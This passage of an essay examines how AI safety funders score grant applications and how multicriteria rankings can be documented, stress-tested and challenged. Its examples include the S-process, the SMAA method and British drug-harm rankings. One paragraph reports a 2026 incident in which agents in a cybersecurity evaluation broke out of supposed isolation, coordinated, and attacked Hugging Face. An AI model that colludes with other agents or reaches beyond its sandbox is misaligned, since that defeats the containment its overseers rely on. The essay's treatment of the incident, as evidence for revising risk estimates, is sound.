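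Rejected applicants learn little from the letters, but the letters don't show how the funders decided, because a funder could score every application carefully and still send a vague letter. Green-Lowe has better evidence of how they decided. He sent a draft of his criticisms to the five largest funders a week before publishing, and says that their corrections did not change his main claim. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that the fund had no formal criteria, and doubted that any "functional fund" did. Green-Lowe answered with examples of foundations that publish scoring rubrics, but the examples don't show that those foundations choose better grants.

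Funders do publish criteria of a looser kind. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance named six considerations:

- a theory of change, meaning an account of how the work would lead to the intended result
- the applicant's track record
- strategic judgement
- awareness of risks
- cost-effectiveness
- a suitable scale

It also warned that staff would judge applications "holistically". The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives similar guidance. It lists theory of change and track record among the factors its grantmakers agree on, but adds that they will sometimes fund a project with a vague case for impact if they think the project is good enough.

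In 2026, Coefficient Giving tells applicants for AI governance money that it isn't seeking work without major relevance to global catastrophe. It also says that applicants who know the thinking behind its grants will probably do better, though it expects many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. These statements help people decide whether to apply. But because they don't include weights, a group with a superb plan and no track record can't tell from them whether the plan makes up for the missing record.

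### Why funders resist

Open Philanthropy has long described its approach as hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures to get a few enormous successes. Suppose project M has a 90% chance of preventing 1 unit of harm, and project N has a 5% chance of preventing 100. N's expected value is 5 units and M's is 0.9, yet a rubric that awards points for a proven method and a likely result would rank M first. The blogger Scott Alexander, who ran his own grants programme, similarly feared in Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* that thinking too hard about what could go wrong would push him towards safe, established projects, although he believed much of the value lay in odd ideas that are hard to quantify.

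This is a good argument against a rubric that favors low-risk projects. It is a weaker argument against rubrics in general, because a funder who wants big successes can score the value of success and the chance of success separately and multiply them.

A deeper objection is that the best judgements may not fit any list of features. One Long-Term Future Fund manager once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe, so that a project lowering the chance by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. He later told Green-Lowe that correct estimates were so difficult that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative best guesses, and that he thought this was the standard view among them. Green-Lowe replies that a rough estimate with honest error bars is still better than none. If grantmakers can't even get the order of magnitude right,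 he says, they should stop choosing between individual projects and fund every plausible one in the best category, which he takes to be advocacy. That last step doesn't work, because people who can't estimate what one grant achieves to within a factor of ten can hardly be sure which category is best.

Grantmakers in the same fund may also disagree with each other, and some funds want them to. The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so a single set of weights would describe none of them. Disagreement between funds can also help applicants, who gain from having two funders who won't make the same mistake. Oliver Habryka, answering questions for the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), said that he had many disagreements with Open Philanthropy's decisions. For funds whose grantmakers disagree, Green-Lowe suggests that each grantmaker publish a personal list.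 *Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications* shows what such a list might look like. It favours information resources, because they are useful in many possible futures and easy to evaluate, and admits to "a soft spot" for projects of pure discovery or beauty. An applicant could learn a lot from a list like that, even without numbers.

Some grants never go through a competition. According to *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust*, an essay on what funding programmes need, Coefficient Giving combines open calls with "active grantmaking", in which staff seek out projects to support. If a grantmaker persuades somebody to found an organisation, there are no rival applications to score. The grantmaker could still write down why that organisation seemed better than the next best use of the money.

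### Gaming

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that published targets would invite abuse. If advocacy groups got points for meetings with congressional staff, they would arrange hundreds of useless ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it.

Suppose a group has 400 working hours. A serious meeting takes 10 hours to prepare and has a 5% chance of improving a bill. A courtesy call takes 2 hours and has a 0.2% chance.

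| How the group spends 400 hours | Meetings | Points, at 1 per 10 meetings | Expected improvements to bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious meetings | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Courtesy calls | 200 | 20 | 0.4 |

The group that games the rubric gets five times the points for a fifth of the results. Green-Lowe would add a factor for the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until the rubric reasonably matched what the funder wants. He compares this with restaurant inspections, where publishing the checklist does no harm because the easiest way to make a kitchen look clean is to clean it. He also thinks that cheating on a five-page rubric is rarely worth the trouble for a million-dollar grant, especially if the funder can overrule the points.

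Whether Green-Lowe is right depends on how closely the things funders count are tied to the outcomes they want. Clean kitchens prevent food poisoning, but the link between a meeting in Congress and a lower risk of catastrophe is indirect and uncertain. When a reader objected that funders could assess advocacy in much more detail than he had implied, Green-Lowe agreed that he had spoken too loosely. He suggested counting favourable press coverage, endorsements in press releases from congressional offices, and edits to bills, adjusted for importance. Edits are harder to fake than meetings, but someone still has to judge which ones matter.

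Vague criteria don't prevent gaming either. If a funder's published advice is to have a clear theory of change, applicants will polish theirs, and those who know a grantmaker personally can find out what else the funder looks for.

### Time and secrecy

In its form letter, the Long-Term Future Fund attributed the lack of feedback to the number of applications. Habryka guessed in 2023 that one Open Philanthropy team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, or about one grant per person per week. Writing to rejected applicants would add to that workload.

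Green-Lowe points out that Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance alone. Foundations typically spend 11% to 15% on overhead, so a twentieth of the overhead on $100 million would be $550,000 to $750,000 a year, enough for a couple of people to design rubrics and explain them. The replies to his post focused on whether such people exist. A grantmaker answered that very few qualified people want the job full time. Many will do ten hours a week, but a fund needs as long to check a part-timer's judgement as a full-timer's, and gets about a quarter of the work. Green-Lowe suggested hiring from ordinary foundations to look at budgets and performance targets, and leaving technical questions to part-time advisers.

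The objection about time applies more to individual feedback letters than to rubrics. A fund writes its rubric once, but the time it spends on letters grows with the number of applicants. At half an hour each, 1,000 letters take 500 hours, or about a quarter of a working year. Green-Lowe says he wouldn't expect letters if funders published their criteria and told applicants their scores.

Funders' reasons for secrecy are harder to deal with. Grantmakers write frank notes about named people and don't want journalists combing through them. Donors may also have limits they prefer not to announce. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy tried to correct some of the misconceptions he kept meeting about what his organisation would and wouldn't fund in AI. A reader then asked whether Open Philanthropy's main donor was closed to policy work from the political right, and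 whether to infer anything from the post not mentioning that donor.

Green-Lowe would let funders keep a criterion like that private. But if it works as a veto, publishing everything else could be worse than publishing nothing, because an applicant who expects 95 points out of 100 might spend months on a proposal that never had a chance. The funder should at least say that it has unpublished limits and offer to check ideas against them before applicants write a full application.

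The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* reveals the fund's standards without exposing anyone. It describes invented grants modelled on real ones that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. Donors can see what a little more money would fund. Applicants can compare their projects with the examples, though they have to guess which features led to acceptance or rejection.

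### Scores without a rubric

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund explained on the EA Forum how it decides which applications to fund. It assigns each application to one manager, who weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then add scores. The fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold. That threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 and had risen to 2.9.

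Three invented projects show what an average does.

| Project | Manager 1 | Manager 2 | Manager 3 | Average | Funded at 2.5? | Funded at 2.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | yes | yes |
| K | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 | yes | no |
| L | 5 | 5 | −2 | 2.7 | yes | no |

At the higher threshold, the fund supports only J, which nobody is excited about. L fails although two of the three managers gave it the top score. The result also depends on who chooses to score, since L would have passed easily if the third manager hadn't scored it. Green-Lowe calls the scores a step in the right direction, but notes that one number without stated factors is still an overall impression. If the managers all lean towards research, averaging their scores won't correct that bias.

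The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises several wealthy donors, uses a more elaborate system called the S-process. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes its main parts. For every applicant, each recommender states how much another dollar would be worth and how that value falls as the applicant gets more money. The recommenders then discuss and adjust these curves.

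A plain ranking of organisations does not show how much money each should get. Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to organisation X is worth 10 units, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $500,000. The first dollar to organisation Y is worth 6 units, and the value falls steadily to zero at $600,000. If the recommender has $350,000 to allocate, the first $200,000 should go to X, because until then another dollar there is worth more than 6 units. The remaining $150,000 should be split so that another dollar is worth the same at either organisation. X ends up with $250,000 and Y with $100,000, and another dollar to either is worth 5 units.

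The donors then draw similar curves for the recommenders to show how much they value letting each one direct more money. This puts the weights on people instead of criteria. If a donor lets a second recommender direct $150,000, and that recommender thinks only organisation Z is worth supporting, Z gets the money even if the first recommender considers it worthless. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them quite like. Donors can also make grants that the process did not endorse.

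Project L would probably do well under this system, and so would an ambitious project that most experts think is hopeless. But the system could also fund a harmful project because one recommender misjudged it. If five recommenders judge a harmful project independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly being excited about it, the chance that at least one is excited is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. So a system that funds projects based on one recommender's enthusiasm needs a separate way to stop harmful grants.

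The curves show precise amounts of money, but not where the values came from. Applicants get anonymous comments and one round of follow-up questions. In Green-Lowe's case, one recommender admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me", and his group could not find out who those people were or what they had said.

Evaluators' personal judgement still matters a lot in newer programmes. *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* lists well-known writers on AI risk as the source of "taste" at Lightcone Commons, which Habryka's team runs. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen discusses Habryka's plans for a better S-process platform.

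### Do evaluators agree, even with themselves?

The case for a rubric would be weaker if experienced people gave consistent answers without one. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) describes a small test of this. Sempere asked six researchers whose judgement he trusted to compare nine grants made four years earlier by estimating how much good each had done relative to what would have happened without it.

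The researchers first estimated the grants' value in two ways. An app showed them pairs of grants, and they said how many times as valuable one was as the other. They also sorted the grants into groups, compared each with a reference grant from its group, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess. They then talked for an hour and divided about 100 units of value among the grants.

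Five people completed both methods for nine grants each, giving 45 pairs of 90% ranges. In 19 pairs, the two ranges did not overlap, even though the same person was judging the same grant. This happened for one grant with the most consistent researcher and for six with the least consistent. Sempere was "very surprised". He also thinks many of the ranges were too narrow, perhaps because some people estimated an average and others the actual value, and narrow ranges are less likely to overlap. Even so, the answers depended heavily on how he asked the question.

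The researchers seemed to agree more after the discussion. Most of them gave a large share of the value to one or two grants and almost none to several others. For the grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, four of the six final ranges lay between 20 and 233, and the narrowest of these ran from 48 to 90. Another ran from −16 to 54, which means that one researcher thought the grant might have done harm. The last ran from 0.1 to 1,000. All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, so they are compatible, but a range as wide as the last is compatible with nearly any estimate. We can't tell exactly how much the discussion increased agreement, because Sempere reports means from before it and medians from after it, and one of the six researchers only read the notes.

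Sempere treats the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy. People may have converged because they learned the same facts, or because they deferred to each other. He suggests asking a separate group to make its own estimates and comparing the two sets. That would show whether the agreement can be reproduced, but not whether the estimates are right, since nobody knows the true value of any of the nine grants.

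*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* also asked people for exchange rates between different uses of money, and readers challenged some of the rates. One reader said that a person who really knows how government works is worth more than ten governance researchers of the kind described. Readers can dispute a rate like that without knowing how each respondent reached it, but they can't check the reasoning.

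Sempere's own alternative makes that possible. He estimated the effect of the Oxford group in steps:

- a 12% chance that somebody builds artificial general intelligence before 2030
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain
- a 90% chance that the builder is DeepMind
- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well

He reports a 0.081-point cut in existential risk, but his numbers multiply to 0.162 points, so he seems to have halved the result by mistake. He then replaces the single numbers with ranges and reports 0.52 points, but the mean implied by those ranges is about 0.05. With both errors corrected, his second estimate is about a third of the first, rather than six times as large. The grant still looks excellent at the prices he assumes for reducing risk. Readers can find both errors in a few minutes because he published every input, which they could not have done if he had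 published only a score such as "4 out of 5".

The whole experiment took 20 to 40 hours. Sempere calculated that evaluating 300 to 1,000 grants a year this way would take 0.5 to 2 full-time staff, though he recommends slower methods for important decisions.

### What divides the two sides

Much of the dispute comes from treating several kinds of openness as one proposal. They help different people, and the objections to them differ.

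| What the funder does | Who gains most | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applications privately on written criteria | The funder | Unusual projects may fit badly |
| Publishes criteria and weights before the deadline | People deciding whether to apply | Gaming |
| Tells applicants their own scores | Rejected applicants | Staff time and arguments |
| Publishes everyone's scores | Donors and outside critics | Confidentiality |

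Green-Lowe's argument about bias supports scoring applications privately, which gives applicants nothing to game and exposes nobody. Funders have little reason not to try private scoring if they can overrule the points. Publishing rough weights also seems worthwhile where a fund has a shared view, since a line such as "we rarely fund groups without a track record" could save an applicant weeks of work. The case for publishing everyone's scores is weaker, because even a low score from one hurried reader could damage a small organisation.

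The sides also disagree about facts. Green-Lowe believes that people can describe most of what makes a good AI safety grant in advance, and that grantmakers who don't do so drift towards what they find familiar. His opponents believe that written criteria miss too much of what matters. Funders could test this by giving 200 old applications to two groups of grantmakers, one using a rubric and the other giving a single overall score, and asking both to rescore some of them months later. If the rubric group were no more consistent than the other group, either with each other or with their own earlier scores, that would be evidence against Green-Lowe's view. Funders could also remove applicants' names and past employers. If this changed the overall scores much more than the rubric scores, it would be evidence against his opponents' view.

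Reviewers could score projects consistently and still be wrong, so funders would also need to know how projects turned out. Rejected projects often never happen, so their results can't be compared with those of funded projects. A fund could address this by choosing at random among applications near its threshold, such as those averaging between 2.5 and 2.9, and later asking reviewers who haven't seen the scores to judge what each project achieved. Longview says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. Publishing how those predictions turned out, with names removed, would be an easy first step.

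To test whether applicants game published weights, a funder could publish its weights for one call for proposals, withhold them for a similar one, and check whether applicants who saw the weights improve only on the items they know will earn points.

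## How can a ranking be documented, tested and challenged?

To check a funder's ranking, outsiders need the scores, the formula and the reasons as well as the criteria and weights. They need these in a form that lets them change one entry and recalculate the result.

A worked example in the UK government's guide to options appraisal shows what can go wrong when a score changes without explanation. The guide scores four imaginary options on four criteria. Option C scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next two. The guide then adjusts the weights slightly and reports that C overtakes A by 83 to 82.5. With the original score of 40, C would have had only 75 and A would have stayed first. The changed score is probably a slip, but a reader who saw only the last table would attribute C's lead to the new weights, when it depended on that score.

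### What to record

A team that wants its ranking to be contestable should keep:

- every measure it considered, including those it dropped and why
- a definition of each criterion, with the levels that score 0 and 100
- each score, with its source, date and range
- each weight, with the person or group who holds it and their reason
- each expert's own answers, under a code name
- the formula, and the spreadsheet or program that applies it
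- everyone's interests in the result, including the funder's
- a dated log of changes

Saeri and colleagues, for example, put their data online and disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for their study. They say the bank reviewed the design but did not influence how they collected, analysed or interpreted the data.

The table below fills in one score and one weight for the running example. Here, measure A is a compulsory outside audit, and every detail is invented.

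| | A score | A weight |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Measure A, risk reduction | Speed |
| Value | 90 | 0.1 |
| Meaning | Percentage of serious incidents prevented by the end of 2032, compared with no audit law | Taking effect in 10 months instead of 30 is worth about 14 percentage points of prevention |
| Range | 60 to 95 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Source | Median of five experts' private answers (60, 88, 90, 93, 95), 12 March 2026 | The regulator's board, 20 March 2026 |
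| Reason | A study of audits in another industry; the expert who said 60 expects companies to hide faults | Members would accept a delay if the measure then prevented clearly more harm |
| Interests | The expert who said 93 works for an auditing firm; the median is 89 without that answer | Two members run departments that would carry out the measure |
| First place changes | Below 77, when C passes A | Above 0.34, when B passes A |
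| Reasons to reopen | A trial in which auditors miss over a quarter of planted faults | A new measure that takes longer than 30 months |

A critic who thinks audits deserve 85 can see at once that A would still rank first with that change. The source line also matters, because the same five answers have a mean of 85 and a median of 90.

The team can test the record by giving it to someone who took no part in the work and seeing whether that person gets the same ranking. The Government Analysis Function advises appointing a reviewer who is independent of the programme, and this test would be a good first task for that reviewer.

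### Break-even weights and scores

The last column of the specimen gives a break-even weight, meaning the weight at which two measures tie. For A and B, call the weight on risk reduction w and let feasibility and speed share the rest equally:

A = 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w

B = 40w + 85(1 − w) = 85 − 45w

The two totals are equal when w = 55 ÷ 105 = 0.524. This break-even weight is 0.5 if speed gets all the remaining weight and 0.545 if feasibility does. Above 0.545, A beats B however the rest is divided, and below 0.5, B beats A. People who disagree about feasibility and speed therefore need to settle their disagreement only if they want to give risk reduction a weight between 0.5 and 0.545.

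The same method works for scores. Under the weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A leads with 72, followed by C with 63 and B with 54. Only four of the nine scores could change the first place on their own:

| Score | Now | First place changes |
|---|---|---|
| A, risk reduction | 90 | below 77 |
| C, risk reduction | 70 | above 83 |
| B, risk reduction | 40 | above 66 |
| C, feasibility | 50 | above 95 |

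A would still rank first if its speed score were 0, so that score doesn't need more work. The Government Analysis Function recommends first changing one input at a time like this, to find the ones that matter most, and then changing several together.

### Trying every set of weights

In 1998 the Finnish researchers Risto Lahdelma, Joonas Hokkanen and Pekka Salminen introduced a method, now called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), for groups that can't agree on weights or don't want to state them. The analyst looks for the weights that would put each option first. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the options under each set and counts how often each option takes each place.

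With three criteria, the share of possible weightings under which A wins can be calculated exactly. All the possible sets of weights form a triangle, and each corner gives all the weight to one criterion. A wins at the risk reduction corner. Measured from that corner, the line where A and B tie crosses one adjoining side 0.455 of the way along and the other 0.5 of the way along, so A wins in 0.455 × 0.5, or 23%, of the triangle.

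| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 11% | 67% |
| B | 77% | 4% | 18% |
| C | 0% | 85% | 15% |

Measure C never ranks first, because a blend of A and B always scores at least as well. But it seldom ranks last, which may explain why committees like such measures.

The 77% is the share of possible weightings under which B ranks first, not the probability that B is the best measure, and most of those weightings may not match anyone's priorities. SMAA therefore also reports the average of the weights that put each option first. These are 0.68, 0.15 and 0.17 for A, and 0.23, 0.39 and 0.38 for B. A board can judge which set is closer to its own view.

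If everyone agrees only that risk reduction should weigh at least as much as either other criterion, A wins in 68% of the remaining cases, compared with 23% of all cases. Changing the list of criteria has a similarly large effect. If the team splits risk reduction into three criteria with the same scores and draws five weights at random, A wins in 65% of cases. Drawing a random weight for each criterion favours themes with more criteria, as unweighted columns do, so analysts should first draw a weight for each major theme and then divide it among that theme's criteria.

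### Uncertain scores, and tiers instead of ranks

The computer can also draw scores at random. With the weights kept at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A's score for risk reduction might range from 60 to 95 and C's from 55 to 80. If the two scores vary independently, A comes first in 58% of runs, C in 41% and B in 1%.

But both scores might come from one study of audits, as in the earlier example. When the computer moves them together, from the bottom of both ranges to the top, A comes first in 79% of runs, C in 13% and B in 9%. The scores and ranges are the same in both cases, so the team needs to know where the scores came from to choose between 58% and 79%. According to the Government Analysis Function, analysts rarely run tests of this kind in MCDA, although they commonly do for costs.

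A lead of 58% to 41% is hardly enough to justify ranking A first and C second. A team can report tiers instead, separating two measures only if one beats the other in, say, at least 80% of runs. In the independent case, A beats B in 88% of runs and C beats B in 91%, but A beats C in only 58%. A and C therefore share the top tier, with B below them. At a 90% threshold, C would still be separated from B but A would not, so the three measures would not divide cleanly into tiers. The team should choose the threshold, and a rule for such cases, before it sees the results.

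### Multicriteria mapping

All these tests depend on the participants accepting one list of criteria. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex developed multicriteria mapping in the 1990s for disputes in which people don't share one. In an early study, he and Sue Mayer used it on genetically modified crops.

The researcher interviews each participant alone, usually for two or three hours. Everyone gets the same core list of options and can add others. Participants then choose and define their own criteria, and they may rule out an option on principle, whatever its scores. They score each option twice on every criterion, once on optimistic assumptions and once on pessimistic ones, and explain what accounts for the difference between the two scores. Finally, they set weights, look at the resulting chart and revise their answers until the chart reflects their views.

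The researcher keeps each person's criteria, weights and reasons separate and compares the charts. Suppose an official scores compulsory audits between 80 and 90 for preventing accidents, and a campaigner scores them between 20 and 85. The campaigner's low score assumes that AI companies choose and pay the auditors, which an average would hide. Both would support audits if a regulator appointed the auditors, and knowing that helps someone drafting a law more than knowing that audits ranked second.

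The method doesn't produce a single ranking, so a funder with one grant to make still has to choose. The map also depends on who takes part. The method works best early in a contested decision, when people can still redesign the measures.

### The British ranking of drug harms

A British ranking of drugs is a good test of what publishing weights achieves, because critics and other researchers have worked on it for more than a decade. In 2007 the psychiatrist David Nutt and colleagues had experts rate drugs from 0 to 3 on physical harm, dependence and social harm, then averaged the ratings without weights. Heroin came first, and alcohol ranked far above LSD and ecstasy, although only alcohol was legal. In *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, Dubljević (2018) recounts the uproar this caused.

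Nutt then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which repeated the exercise with MCDA. Nutt, King and Phillips published the result in 2010 as *Drug harms in the UK*. The committee scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. On each criterion the most harmful drug got 100, and 0 meant no harm. The experts set the weights by swing weighting. They decided, for example, that deaths directly from a drug, such as overdoses, should get 80% of the weight of deaths it contributes to, such as those from lung cancer. Harm to users got 46% of the total weight and harm to others got 54%. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug with an overall score of 72, followed by heroin with 55 and crack with 54.

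The sharpest criticism came from *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011), which argued that the committee had measured harm to users per person but harm to others mostly for the whole country, and that adding the two made no sense. Tobacco and GHB, a sedative used as a party drug, both scored 37 for harm to users, although Britain had 170 times as many smokers (8.5 million) as GHB users (about 50,000). Overall, tobacco scored 26 and GHB scored 19.

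Caulkins and colleagues also objected to the additive formula because a weighted sum misses the danger that comes from combining harms. A substance that causes dependence and no other harm is of no particular concern, and neither is a poison that nobody wants to take, but a substance that is both addictive and toxic is dangerous. They regarded the weights as value judgements that the public could not simply delegate to scientists. They also thought that even a perfect ranking of drugs would rank the wrong things, because "Users may choose between drugs, but societies choose between policies." Banning alcohol could be a mistake even if it were the most harmful drug. Any cut-off between 27 and 54 points would have banned crack but allowed powder cocaine, which people can easily turn into crack.

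Other critics questioned the scores. According to Dubljević, the psychologist Andrew Parrott thought that ecstasy and khat, a stimulant leaf, probably scored low because the experts knew little about their effects. An essay published by the Transnational Institute went further and argued that nobody can assign harm to a drug separately from its users, dose and setting.

Nutt defended the 2007 model, saying "It ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful" (Medical Xpress, 2011). He pointed out that the law already reduces each drug's harms to a single class. That is a fair answer to people who object to any single number, but it doesn't answer the point about policies. A later study addressed that point by scoring four policies for alcohol and cannabis, from a free market to prohibition, on 27 criteria. State control came first for both drugs.

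Caulkins and colleagues would replace the drug ranking with a table that has a column for each kind of harm and no total. Each drug would have at least two rows, one for the present law and one for a changed law. A table of AI safety measures could likewise show the expected harm with and without each measure. Someone would still have to weigh the columns, and unless they stated their weights, nobody else could see how they had done it.

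Later panels mostly reached similar results. Van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues (2015) had 40 experts from across the EU score 20 drugs and set new weights. In their *European rating of drug harms*, alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack 50. *The Australian drug harms ranking study* used 25 experts and the same number of criteria as the European study. A panel of 23 in New Zealand assessed harms for the whole population and separately for young people and for Māori, according to Drug Science, the organisation that Nutt's committee became. Alcohol and methamphetamine ranked as the most harmful drugs in both Australia and New Zealand.

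The British panel ranked alcohol first, but the American panel ranked it fifth. Broman (2026) reports that 17 experts gave fentanyl 90, methamphetamine 84, crack 83, heroin 82 and alcohol 73. The panels differed on alcohol even though their totals for the drugs they both scored have a correlation of 0.87. Broman treats the high correlations between panels as evidence of validity, but they show mainly that people who use this method agree with each other. If Parrott is right about ecstasy and khat, other panels of Western drug experts could share the error.

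The drug rankings were fairly stable when researchers changed the weights. Fentanyl stayed first in the American study even when deaths caused directly by the drug got no weight. In *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments*, researchers applied the published EU weights to their own ratings of 13 substances and found no relevant change in the order.

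Readers can run such a test on the British ranking because the committee published its weights and part scores. Alcohol's 72 points were made up of 26 for harm to users and 46 for harm to others, and crack's 54 were made up of 37 and 17. Dividing each part score by its weight gives alcohol about 57 out of 100 for harm to users and 85 for harm to others, and crack about 80 and 31. Crack would overtake alcohol only if harm to users got more than about 69% of the weight. Anyone who disputes alcohol's first place because of the weights therefore has to argue that harm to users matters more than twice as much as harm to others.

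Changing the weights cannot fix an unclear criterion. Some members of the American panel wanted to score the harm to each user separately from the number of users. Lawrence Phillips, who ran the meeting and had co-written the British paper, told them that earlier panels had considered both together. But Caulkins and colleagues had read the British paper as measuring harm per person, and its equal scores for tobacco and GHB suggest that the number of users counted for little. A sentence in each criterion's definition stating whether to count the number of users could have prevented this disagreement.

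### A procedure for objections

Broman recommends a public consultation in which different groups say how they would weight the harms. The drug studies had no formal process for handling criticism, so critics wrote journal articles and waited for the next panel. A regulator ranking safety measures could set up a quicker process.

Anyone should be able to object to a ranking, because the people a measure protects are often not on the panel. An objector should name one entry in the record, explain what is wrong with it and, if the entry is a number, propose another.

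| Disputed entry | What the objector should supply | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| A score | New evidence, or an error in the old evidence | Experts who did not give the score |
| A weight | The trade-off they reject, and the one they would accept | The board that set the weight |
| A criterion or scale | A case that the definition gets wrong | The team and its outside reviewer |
| A dropped measure | A reason to think it could reach the top tier | The team and its outside reviewer |
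| An undeclared interest | The facts | The outside reviewer |

When someone challenges the ranking, the team should first recalculate it as if the objection were right, which takes minutes with a working spreadsheet. If someone says that A should score 80 for risk reduction, A's total falls to 65, still above C's 63, so the team can log the objection and answer it with others at the end of the month. If the proposed score is 70, A's total falls to 58 and C takes first place, so the team should answer before anyone acts on the ranking, for example within 30 days.

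Small objections can also change the ranking in combination, even if none would alone. Raising C's score for risk reduction from 70 to 75 would not put it ahead of A, and neither would cutting A's score to 80, but both changes together would put C ahead by 66.5 to 65. The team should therefore rerun the ranking whenever it accepts a change, and again with all the open objections included.

If a board considers an objection to a weight but keeps its own priorities, it should publish the ranking under the objector's weights beside the official one. Companies that dislike a measure could flood the team with objections, much as applicants can game published criteria. The team can keep the workload small by logging minor objections in batches, and it should record who sent them.

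### When to ask the experts again

Recalculating is enough when someone corrects a number. If the facts behind the experts' answers have changed, the team needs new answers. It can list the likely triggers in advance, as in the last row of the specimen:

- a measurement falls outside the range recorded for a score
- a new law or product changes what a measure would do
- an event contradicts an assumption that experts gave as a reason
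- the answers reach an agreed age, such as 12 months

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. A team should ask experts again for any estimate of how well isolation works that assumed agents could not coordinate, because the incident contradicts that assumption. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave their last ratings in November 2025, so those ratings can't reflect the incident. An estimate of how well screening DNA orders works could stay as it is.

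The incident is a weaker reason to ask for new weights. It may have changed how likely experts think a loss of control is, but that doesn't determine how much a year's delay is worth. The team should revise the weights if a scale has changed or the board has new members or duties. If it asks for weights soon after a frightening event, it would be wise to ask again some months later and compare the answers.

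### What the record costs

A detailed record can make guesses look like measurements. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their definitions of harm could move some risks across the 10% threshold in their headline finding. Phillips told the American drug panel that, in his experience, errors of up to five points in a score don't affect the overall results. That is true of A and C: if A's score for risk reduction is five points too high and C's is five points too low, A still wins by 68.5 to 66.5. If both errors are seven points, C wins. Publishing a range next to each score helps readers more than a general caution at the front.

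Experts may also be less frank if their employers can read their answers. The American study names all 17 experts, but they agreed on each score in open discussion, so the published scores don't show who argued for what. Researchers who want the data must submit a proposal and sign an agreement. Publishing each expert's answers under a code would help critics more than a list of names. On a panel of five, though, colleagues may recognise the one expert who worked at a certain company, so the team may have to leave out job details or some of the written reasons.

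Some reasons for a score are dangerous to publish, such as an explanation of how to get past a filter. The team can publish the score and its range, mark the reason as withheld, and put it in an annex that only the outside reviewer reads. It should then recalculate the ranking with each of these scores at the top and bottom of its range. If the ranking doesn't change, outsiders lose little by not seeing the reasons. If it does, they have to trust the reviewer, and the team should tell them so.

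The main drawback of documenting every score is probably the time it takes. The American panel met for two days to score 19 drugs on 18 criteria, a total of 342 scores. Even if the experts had spent eight hours a day only on scoring, they would have had less than three minutes for each. Writing a full entry for every score at 20 minutes each would have taken another 114 hours. The meeting also cost money. Phillips received $10,000 to run it and write up the results, and most of the experts from other institutions received $500.

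Most entries don't need that much detail. In the A, B, C example, only four of the nine scores could change first place on their own, so the team could write full entries for those and give the other five a source, a date and a range. The Government Analysis Function says that the consequences of a poor decision and the risk of a challenge should determine how rigorous an analysis is. A small grant may need only a page, but a regulator about to impose a duty on every AI company should expect lawyers to go through each line.
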